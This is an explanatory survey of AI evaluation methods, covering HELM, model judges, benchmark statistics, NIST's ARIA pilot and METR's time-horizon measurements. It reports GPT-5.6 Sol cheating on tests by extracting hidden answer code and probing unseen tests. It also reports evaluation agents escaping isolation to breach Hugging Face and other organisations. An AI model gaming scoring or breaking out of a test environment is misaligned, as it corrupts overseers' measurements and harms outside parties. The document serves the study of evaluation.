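HELM grew into general software for running tests, with public tables of results. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) described a smaller set of scenarios, which used only five of MMLU's 57 subjects to save effort. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists offshoots for images, audio, medicine and tabular data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have looked after the software since 1 June 2026, and the maintainers will add no new results to the public tables. The old results will become harder to reproduce as companies withdraw the models.

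Other groups combine many tests into a single number. Epoch AI, for example, publishes an index of overall capability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. A single number makes it easy to follow which model leads over time, but it hides the differences between tasks that HELM's grid was meant to show.

The software that runs the tests can itself introduce errors. Stanford CRFM corrected *HELM Arabic* (2025) in June 2026 because a bug in the first version had left out the passages that some reading-comprehension questions referred to. Fixing the bug changed some scores only slightly, and such small changes are easy to overlook. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, studied 57 programs that run tests and more than 16,000 problems that users had reported. Scoring errors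 made up 8.3% of the problems, well behind missing features and poor documentation. Only 22.8% of the programs calculate how uncertain a score is.

### Human raters and model judges

An evaluator can score a summary automatically by counting the words it shares with a reference summary. But "the minister denied taking the money" and "the minister admitted taking the money" share five of their six words, though they have opposite meanings. When Liang and colleagues looked at summaries of news stories, they saw differences in quality that these automatic scores mostly did not reflect.

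People can see the difference between "denied" and "admitted", but their ratings also have problems. Dhar and colleagues found complaints in the literature that studies apply inconsistent criteria, that raters differ in expertise, that results depend on the rating scale, and that the ranking of systems can be unstable. Written criteria, practice on reference examples and a pilot study help, but they add to the cost, which is already high when someone has to read thousands of replies.

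Evaluators often use one language model to judge another's replies. They give the judge the question, the reply and a marking scheme and ask for a grade, or show it two replies and ask which is better. Dhar and colleagues report that such judges favour longer replies and replies in certain positions, such as the first of two. Automatic scores built on a language model can also favour text resembling that model's own output, which is a reason not to let a company's model judge rival models.

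The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders. Suppose a judge prefers model A's reply on 70 of 100 questions when it comes first, but on only 50 when it comes second. The average, 60, is a better estimate than either. Swapping the order doesn't correct a bias toward longer replies, because the same reply is longer in both orders. Giving the judge a reference answer can help it detect that a long reply is wrong.

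Whatever the remedy, someone has to check the judge against people. Say that a judge and a panel of people both mark the same 200 replies as acceptable or not:

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 144 | 20 | 164 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

They agree on 176 replies, or 88%. But both accept most replies, so they would often agree by luck. If their decisions were unrelated, both would accept 0.82 × 0.74 of the replies and both would reject 0.18 × 0.26, which makes 65% agreement by chance. The kappa statistic measures how much of the remaining distance they cover:

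$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.88-0.65}{1-0.65} \approx 0.65$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A judge that accepted everything would agree with these people 74% of the time and have a kappa of zero. Zhao and colleagues, who used language models to sort their thousands of user reports, got a kappa above 0.87 against labels that people had agreed on.

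A judge with a moderate kappa can still be useful, because prediction-powered inference estimates its errors and corrects for them. In the table, the judge accepts 82% of the replies and people accept 74%, so the judge's rate is eight points too high. If it then accepts 80% of another 5,000 replies, the corrected estimate is 72%. The standard error is about 2.4 points, nearly all of it from the 200 replies that people checked. Those 200 human marks alone would give a standard error of 3.1 points, so the 5,000 machine judgements reduce it by about a fifth. They would reduce it far more if the judge and the people disagreed less often.

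### How precise a benchmark score is

If a model answers 90% of a benchmark's 198 questions correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 86% to 94%. Developers often announce gains smaller than this margin of error of about 4 points.

Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Say the first gets 178 of 200 questions right and the second 170, a gap of four points. If the models had answered different sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be 3.3 points, and the lead could easily be luck. But if they answered the same questions and differed on only 12, with the first right on ten of those and the second on two, the standard error is 1.7 points and luck is an unlikely explanation. An evaluator can do this calculation only if the results for each question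 are available, which is a good reason to publish them.

These formulas treat the questions as a sample from a larger set. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on exactly these questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. The estimate may be the same for both, but the uncertainty differs.

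The reason is that a score varies for two reasons, and only one of them matters for benchmark accuracy. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model gets question $i$ right on any one attempt. Write $W$ for the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures how inconsistent the model is on a given question, and $V$ for the variance of $p_i$ from question to question. With $n$ questions and $m$ attempts at each,

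$$SE_{benchmark} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{nm}} \qquad SE_{generalised} = \sqrt{\frac{V}{n}+\frac{W}{nm}}$$

If the model always gets 168 of the 198 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time, its benchmark accuracy is 89.9%.

| Attempts per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy (points) | Standard error, generalised accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
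| 10 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.8 |

With one attempt per question, the ordinary formula is correct for generalised accuracy but gives nearly twice the right figure for benchmark accuracy. A few more attempts per question give a precise estimate of the model's accuracy on these 198 questions, but the evaluator needs more questions to estimate generalised accuracy much more precisely.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks and compared ways of calculating the uncertainty in the scores. NIST's *New Report* summarises their work and includes results from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The uncertainty intervals were wider for generalised accuracy, meaning accuracy on the broader population of questions, than for accuracy on the benchmark itself. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on that broader population.

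The report recommends a further step, the generalised linear mixed model, which statisticians use in other fields but AI evaluators rarely do. A simple version gives each language model $j$ an ability $a_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $d_i$, and assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i$$

A model with an ability of 2.2 has a 90% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty ($d=0$) and a 67% chance on one with a difficulty of 1.5. In the 22-model comparison, mixed models gave about the same accuracies as simple averages, with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on the added assumptions. For example, the intervals may be too narrow if the difficulties fall into two clumps, although the method offers some ways to check the assumptions.

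The estimated difficulties also show that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the writers misjudged how hard their questions were.

Mixed-effects models also separate inconsistency in repeated answers to the same question from differences between questions. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on spotting invalid arguments. Results on the table problems were more consistent for each question but varied more between questions. A model that fails a table problem tends to fail it again, so asking several times and taking the majority answer would probably help less with the tables than with the arguments.

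### From statistics to guidance

An interval does not account for a poor choice of questions. "Questions of the same kind" means questions the same writers would have produced by the same methods, and these may have little to do with what users ask. Dhar and colleagues list the common failures of construct validity: vague definitions of the ability, tasks that cover only part of it, and broad claims from narrow scores. HELM Lite's five subjects, which range from abstract algebra to US foreign policy, provide little evidence about general knowledge.

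NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) addressed these choices in a draft guide, AI 800-2, published on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff. CAISI took comments until 31 March, and in July an international guide still linked to the initial draft.

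Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups objected that NIST's draft guidance says too little about testing for discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), which led them, had tried the draft by testing whether language models steer home buyers towards particular neighbourhoods based on race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that the most important decisions came at the start, when the group chose what to measure, and that existing benchmarks weren't built to detect steering. The group's automatic scoring also missed invented facts and faulty prompts, which people found by reading the raw output. The whole test depended on a judge model that its owner could withdraw at any time.

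The groups want NIST to require discrimination tests, human review and monitoring after release for systems used in areas such as housing, lending and employment. NIST can't require anything through a voluntary guide, and monitoring falls outside a document about automated benchmarks. CAISI says it expects to write further guides for other kinds of evaluation. The point about objectives is harder to dismiss, because an evaluator can follow every step for running and reporting a test and still have chosen one that would never reveal the harm.

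*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The document is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks, and it leaves the testing of agents to other guides. It asks evaluators to define the ability they want to measure, state what the definition excludes, and explain why the chosen tasks represent that ability. It also warns that automation tempts people to measure whatever a machine can easily score, and tells evaluators to compare any model judge's scores with human scores.

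The network addresses HELM's dilemma about prompts by separating scoring from prompting. Scoring should be the same for every model. Prompts should also be the same if the aim is to compare models under identical conditions, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should look for the prompt that suits it. She also has to report how many attempts she allowed, because a model that solves a problem half the time will solve it at least once in five tries 97% of the time, and either figure might be given as its score.

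Searching for a good prompt brings back the risk of adaptive overfitting, so the network recommends trying prompts on one part of the benchmark and reporting results only from another. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of questions for a first look, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score, though it adds that the number of questions in each part matters more than the percentage. On a benchmark of 198 questions, a quarter is about 50. At 90% accuracy, the standard error on 50 questions is 4.2 percentage points, twice the error on all 198.

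## NIST's ARIA pilot with scripted, adversarial and ordinary use

Benchmarks like those in HELM test a language model directly, but the public usually uses the model through an application built on it. A meal-planning application might add standing instructions that the user never sees, a database of recipes for the model to search, and a filter that blocks some answers. The application can be safer than the model alone if it checks every recipe against the user's list of allergies, or less safe if it copies recipes from an unreliable website.

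Testing the application shows the combined effect of all these parts, which is what matters to the user. But the evaluator can't easily tell which part caused a failure, and the result may stop applying when the developer changes any part.

In 2024 NIST started a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to test applications together with the people who use them. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The applications stayed on their developers' servers and NIST reached them over the internet, so it had only black-box access. The rules required each application to start every session in the same state and carry over nothing it had learned from earlier testers. NIST's software could request an application's version, but the developer chose the reply,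 so NIST couldn't use it to confirm that the application hadn't changed.

### Harmless tasks in place of real risks

NIST used harmless tasks as stand-ins to avoid testing with real private data or dangerous information. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) pairs each task with a risk.

| Task | What the application should do | Real risk it stands for |
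|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Release of private data, intellectual property or dangerous material |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet, allergies and tastes | Worse performance for some groups of users |
| Pathfinder | Give correct travel information | False statements made with confidence |

Each task has a guardrail, a rule about what the application may and may not tell the user. An application violates the guardrail by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content. An application that refused to discuss television at all would fail, even though it never revealed an ending.

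Pathfinder is close to the risk it represents, because a made-up flight time is itself a confident false statement. TV Spoilers is further from its risk, because developers train models to refuse requests for dangerous material but have little reason to train them to hide the plot of a sitcom. An application could therefore leak spoilers and still protect more serious secrets. Meal Planner covers groups with different diets. An earlier draft of the plan also named poor performance in languages other than English, but NIST planned the whole pilot in English. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) promise to examine how well the tasks approximate the risks in each round of testing.

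### Three levels of testing

Every application went through three levels of testing. The first, called model testing although it tests the application, uses fixed prompts to confirm that the application can do what its developer claims. The pilot report, NIST (2025), prints all the prompts, of which three are for television, eight for meals and five for travel. The television prompts concern the series *Friends*. The first asks for the plot with no spoilers beyond episode 22 of season 4, and the other two ask about the love interests of Chandler and Monica, who become a couple soon after that episode. Most of the meal prompts are variations on cooking hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with conditions such as a vegetarian diet, a budget under $50 or a nut allergy.

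Fixed prompts take little effort to run, and an evaluator can repeat them exactly after the developer changes the application. But an evaluator can't tell from three prompts about one sitcom how well an application protects the plots of other series. Schwartz and colleagues kept this level small because they assumed that developers had already tested their applications thoroughly.

The second level is red teaming, in which people try to make the application fail. NIST told its red teamers to "break" the guardrails in either direction, for example by getting Pathfinder to give directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu. They reported how many attacks they tried, how many worked, how much effort they took, and whether it was obvious when an attack succeeded.

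Red teaming is good at showing that a failure is possible. A single recipe with peanuts, given to a user who has said she is allergic to them, is enough, however many attempts it took. The success rate is much harder to interpret, because it depends on the attackers' skill and patience. A red team may find nothing because it didn't think of the right attack. If an attack works one time in ten, a red teamer who tries it once will probably conclude that the guardrail holds, while one who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of breaking it. Neither result shows how often an ordinary user would encounter the failure.

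Field testing, the third level, is meant to fill that gap. NIST planned to recruit volunteers from the federal government, who may not resemble the public. Testers first chatted with an application about any topic they liked. Then they used one application for each task, choosing their own series, meal or trip, and stopped when they had the information they needed. Afterward they answered a questionnaire about how helpful, accurate and complete the answers were, whether the application had broken its guardrail, and whether they would now watch the series, cook the meal or take the trip.

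Users can't always recognise a failure. Someone who hasn't seen a series may not know that she has read a spoiler, and someone planning a first visit to a city may not notice an invented museum. NIST therefore also had trained annotators read the conversations. For one television application, at least half the field testers strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, which gave it a risk score of 0 on that question. The annotators' score for guardrail violations was 3.26 out of 10. The two scores measure slightly different things, because the annotators also counted withheld information as a violation.

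### Annotating 508 conversations

Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations from the three levels. For each conversation, they first judged whether the application had violated its guardrail, using reference material such as facts about the series. NIST did not tell them which level a conversation came from, but Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that attacks are often easy to recognise. An annotator who recognised one might have looked harder for a violation.

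The annotators then calibrated their judgments by discussing difficult cases and trying to agree. The counts of guardrail violations before and after calibration were very different.

| Did the application violate its guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No answer, because of the reply to an earlier question | 223 | – |
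| Total | 964 | 267 |

The share of yes-or-no answers that were yes fell from 29% before calibration to 18% afterwards. The first column counts annotations, about two for each conversation. The second may count one agreed decision per conversation, in which case it covers only slightly more than half of the 508 conversations. The fall from 185 to 49 therefore does not mean that three-quarters of the violations turned out to be mistakes. The share of yes answers could have fallen because annotators changed their minds, because the second column covers a different mix of conversations, or both.

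In the first round, over a third of the annotations gave no verdict, which suggests that the question was hard. A kappa statistic calculated on the first-round answers would measure how far the annotators agreed when they worked separately. Agreement after discussion can't measure this, because one annotator may have persuaded the other.

### The scoring tree

NIST combines the annotations and questionnaires in the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. "Contextual robustness" means that an application keeps working in a variety of real situations and for users with different expectations. The index is a tree with individual answers at the bottom and an overall score at the top, and each level above the answers summarises the one below. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher means more risk. The pilot's trees cover only the risk that the application isn't valid and reliable.

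NIST published three of these trees. Application A planned travel, B discussed television and C planned meals.

| | A (travel) | B (television) | C (meals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing: annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| **Model testing score** | **0.72** | **2.29** | **6.30** |
| Red teaming: annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming: testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| **Red teaming score** | **2.88** | **3.55** | **3.39** |
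| Field testing: annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing: testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| **Field testing score** | **2.36** | **4.29** | **2.80** |
| **Overall score** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each column covers a different application doing a different task and the scores have no measure of uncertainty. C's score of 6.30 is therefore not evidence that C is worse than A. The table is useful for seeing how each application got its overall score.

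For A, the annotators' scores on the five model-testing questions were 0 for not working as claimed, 0 for ignoring the request, 3.00 for violating the guardrail, 0 for out-of-date information and 0.62 for user dissatisfaction. Their average is 0.72. In red teaming, the annotators' 3.52 and the testers' 2.24 average 2.88. Field testing comes to 2.36 in the same way. The overall score is the largest of the three:

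$$S_A = \max(0.72,\ 2.88,\ 2.36) = 2.88$$

The design document had proposed equally weighted averages with a maximum above them. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which describes the same three trees, confirms that NIST used this method, except for the field testers' questionnaires, where it used the median.

B's overall score of 4.29 depends on using the median, rather than the average, of its field testers' scores on five questions. Those scores were 0, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 5.00, which have a median of 5.00 and an average of 3.33. With the average, B's field testing score would be 3.46, and its overall score would be 3.55, set by red teaming. A score of 5.00 doesn't indicate strong dislike, since it corresponds to the middle of the questionnaire's seven-point scale.

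Taking the maximum has a larger effect on C. C's overall score comes entirely from the eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs. Its field testing score could double, from 2.80 to 5.60, without changing the overall score. Averaging the three levels would give C 4.16 and A 1.99.

Using the maximum keeps a weakness visible when an application does well with scripts and ordinary users but badly under attack. An average would partly hide that weakness, and Schwartz and colleagues wanted to prevent strengths in one area from obscuring weaknesses in another. But random error tends to push the maximum up. If an application's true score is 3 at every level and each measured score has a standard error of 1, the largest of the three will average about 3.85. The level with the least data tends to have the most erratic score, so it is the most likely to set the result.

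The lower levels of the score are still averages, so good results on some measures can offset bad results on others. In field testing, the annotators' score gives a guardrail violation no more weight than low-value information, although a dangerous recipe is presumably worse than a long-winded one for a user with a nut allergy.

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons why C did so much worse in model testing than in field testing. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, C may struggle with single scripted prompts, or the prompts may not represent how people plan meals. The first can't explain much of the gap, because the annotators also found fewer problems when people used the application. On the five questions that annotators answered at every level, C averages 6.30 in model testing, 3.41 in red teaming and 2.84 in field testing. Chance could also explain some of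 the gap, since Greenberg and colleagues note that C's high scores come from small samples.

### Weak points in the design

The user perceptions came from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. If each field tester used one application per task, the seven applications had an average of about eight field testers each. If none of the eight saw a failure, the result would show only that the application probably fails for under 31% of users. The pilot could find common problems but had little chance of measuring rare ones, such as an ingredient that harms one user in 500.

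The annotation procedure also skews some of the scores. Under the design document, annotators judged content quality and dialogue flow only in conversations where they had found a guardrail violation. If an application was found to violate a guardrail in only one of 50 conversations, its scores for these qualities would come from that conversation alone. Leaving out the content questions lowers A's annotator score in field testing from 3.06 to 2.13.

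Some of these scores are also suspiciously alike. For low-value information, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming and either 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. Three different models doing three different tasks would be unlikely to score so similarly. The entire pilot had only 65 annotations of content, so the scores may reflect the annotators' habits or NIST's data processing more than the applications.

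NIST decided which questions measure validity and reliability after testing ended, in a step it calls the crosswalk. Maffey and colleagues recommend the opposite order, with requirements set before evidence is gathered. Five of the field questionnaire's 13 rating questions count towards the score, including one on how satisfying the information was. Satisfaction is a debatable sign of validity, since a user can be very pleased with an itinerary that includes an invented museum. Without that question, B's overall score would fall from 4.29 to 3.55.

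### NIST's plans for the next version

NIST intends to do the crosswalk while it writes the questions, so that the annotations and questionnaires measure the same things. It is also considering weights that would let a guardrail violation count for more than a wordy answer. Greenberg and colleagues want to make the scales more consistent and validate the index formally.

They are also looking at ways to calculate uncertainty, including bootstrapping. To bootstrap a CoRIx score, an evaluator would draw conversations at random from those she has, putting each one back before drawing the next, until she had a new set of the same size. She would calculate the whole tree from that set, then repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the resulting overall scores estimates the uncertainty in the original score, and she could also count how often each level supplied the maximum. For C, she would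 only be resampling answers to the same eight prompts, so the calculation could not show how C would have done on a script about breakfast.

That requires more prompts and more people. The 2024 plan was for hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers once the programme was fully running. With 2,000 field testers for one application, a failure that affects one user in 500 would turn up about four times.

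## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of agents that react to tests

The applications in NIST's pilot only answered questions. An agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, such as editing files, running programs and reading the results. An evaluator can often score an agent's finished work automatically, but an agent that can run programs can also look for ways around the scoring. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. METR's estimates of how long a task Sol could complete ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

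### How METR measures a time horizon

Readers can't tell from a benchmark score of 70% how much work a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, proposed measuring tasks by how long they take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

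The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures how long most of the tasks take people by paying professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The contractors don't know the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for an employee who knows the project. The horizon is measured in human time, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

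To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. It adjusts the scaffold on a small set of development tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Programs and people look for runs in which the model may have cheated, and several reviewers decide how to score them. METR then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. If *t* is the length of a task for people, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the probability of success is

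$$P = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

At *t* = *h* the bracket equals 1 and the probability is one half. The same equation can be written as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b\,(\log h - \log t)$$

which is close to the ability-and-difficulty model that NIST recommends for benchmarks. The difference is that METR takes each task's difficulty from the human time, whereas the NIST researchers estimated difficulty from the models' own results.

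### The 50% and 80% horizons

On METR's original suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two figures are enough to find *b*. At 80% success, $(t/h)^b$ has to equal 0.2/0.8, so

$$\left(\frac{27}{289}\right)^b = 0.25 \qquad b = \frac{\ln 0.25}{\ln (27/289)} \approx 0.58$$

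The fitted curve then predicts the model's success at any length.

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The two horizons are so far apart because the curve is shallow. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only about a third. If *b* were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, or 72 minutes. The curve is shallow because the time a task takes a human only loosely predicts whether an agent will succeed. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

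The 50% horizon works well for comparing models and tracking change over time, because it is in the middle of the curve, which a few odd results affect the least. The 80% horizon is more useful to someone who wants to delegate a task without redoing it, although one failure in five is still a lot if nobody checks the work. For Opus 4.5, the equation would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

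### Repeating the same task

Neither horizon shows whether an agent that has solved a task would solve it again. An agent might always solve a third of its tasks, never solve another third, and solve each of the rest half the time. Its average success rate would be 50%, and in five attempts at each task it would solve 66% of the tasks at least once and 34% every time. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average, but it would solve 97% at least once and only 3% every time. The first agent is much more useful, provided the user can learn which tasks belong to which third.

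In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out twelve measures of this kind, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The conference version covers 15 models on two benchmarks. In their own summary, AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the researchers describe how they ran each task five times with the instructions reworded, caused faults in the agents' tools, and asked the agents how confident they were that they had solved the task. Outcome consistency scores ranged from 30% to 75%. Over 18 months, accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only modestly, and the three main providers had similar results.

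The overall consistency score is harder to interpret than the outcome score. According to Princeton HAL, the group's public results site, a third of the consistency score depends on whether the outcome repeats, a third on whether the agent takes similar steps, and a third on whether it uses similar amounts of computing. An agent therefore loses points if it reaches the right answer by a different route each time, even though many users wouldn't mind the different routes.

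Princeton HAL's *Key Findings* also reports that agents' stated confidence has become noticeably better calibrated in recent models, but no better at separating the tasks they will solve from those they won't. An agent can be well calibrated and still not show its user which results to check, like the crack detector that scored every blade 0.10.

### The shortage of long tasks

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, of which only 14 would take a person eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks, including 31 that long. It had measured human times for only five of the 31. The times for the other 26 are estimates, and errors in them affect the measured time horizon. If all 26 estimates are double the true times, the measured horizon could be nearly double the true one for a model that passes most of the shorter tasks but only some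 of the long ones.

The new suite changed the measured horizons of existing models. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320, and its 95% interval narrowed from 110 to 1,268 minutes to 170 to 729 minutes, which is still very wide. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the newer tasks are probably drawn from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had also removed or revised dozens of the older tasks, generally because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, the same kinds of fault that spoiled some coding benchmarks.

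On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Such a penalty tends to flatten the curve. For a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so too strong a penalty would overstate the model's horizon.

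The straight-line relationship with the logarithm of human time is also an assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without it. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for the models, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes doublings at different points on the chart hard to compare, though it doesn't mean the growth is an illusion.

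By May 2026, METR's task suite was barely hard enough to measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR can locate the point where a model fails half the time only if the suite contains enough tasks the model can't complete.

### Three horizons for one model

METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a second version that OpenAI called "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning text. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to do better without solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected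 answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about tests it wasn't supposed to see.

| How METR counts the runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of what Sol can do. The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

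All three methods are flawed. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. If a model cheats most on the tasks it finds hardest, discarding those runs leaves the easier tasks. In Sol's case, discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

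The scoring rule can move the result so far because the curve is shallow. Suppose an agent attempts 12 tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 83% if cheating counts as success. With the slope from the Opus 4.5 example, those rates correspond to horizons of about 5, 50 and 250 hours.

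Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, and behind Mythos. This ranking is unreliable because it depends on both how capable each model is and how often it cheated. METR says that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get a different rate from the same model.

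METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend, and relied little on the horizon itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, likewise puts Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

METR published its next large update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used tests relevant to automating AI research, and they say in the rest of the title that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the new suite has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones.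 Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, welcomed the change of tasks and said the weak results didn't surprise him. Open-ended tasks are also harder to cheat on because there is no scoring program to attack, but they take up METR's staff time and its judges may disagree.

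### Agents that left the test

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR examined the agents' records for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). The evaluation involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

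Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as the Anadolu news agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). One of the models had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

Timnit Gebru, who worked on the Gender Shades audit, and the linguist Emily Bender argue that the incidents were fundamentally security failures. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (2026), an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, they say the usual talk of a "rogue model" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They are right about who is responsible. A laboratory that tests a dangerous tool has to keep it contained, and Anthropic itself blames the configuration. But better containment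 would not have changed what the agents attempted, and an evaluator needs to know that hundreds of them would attack an outside company while trying to understand a scoring rule.

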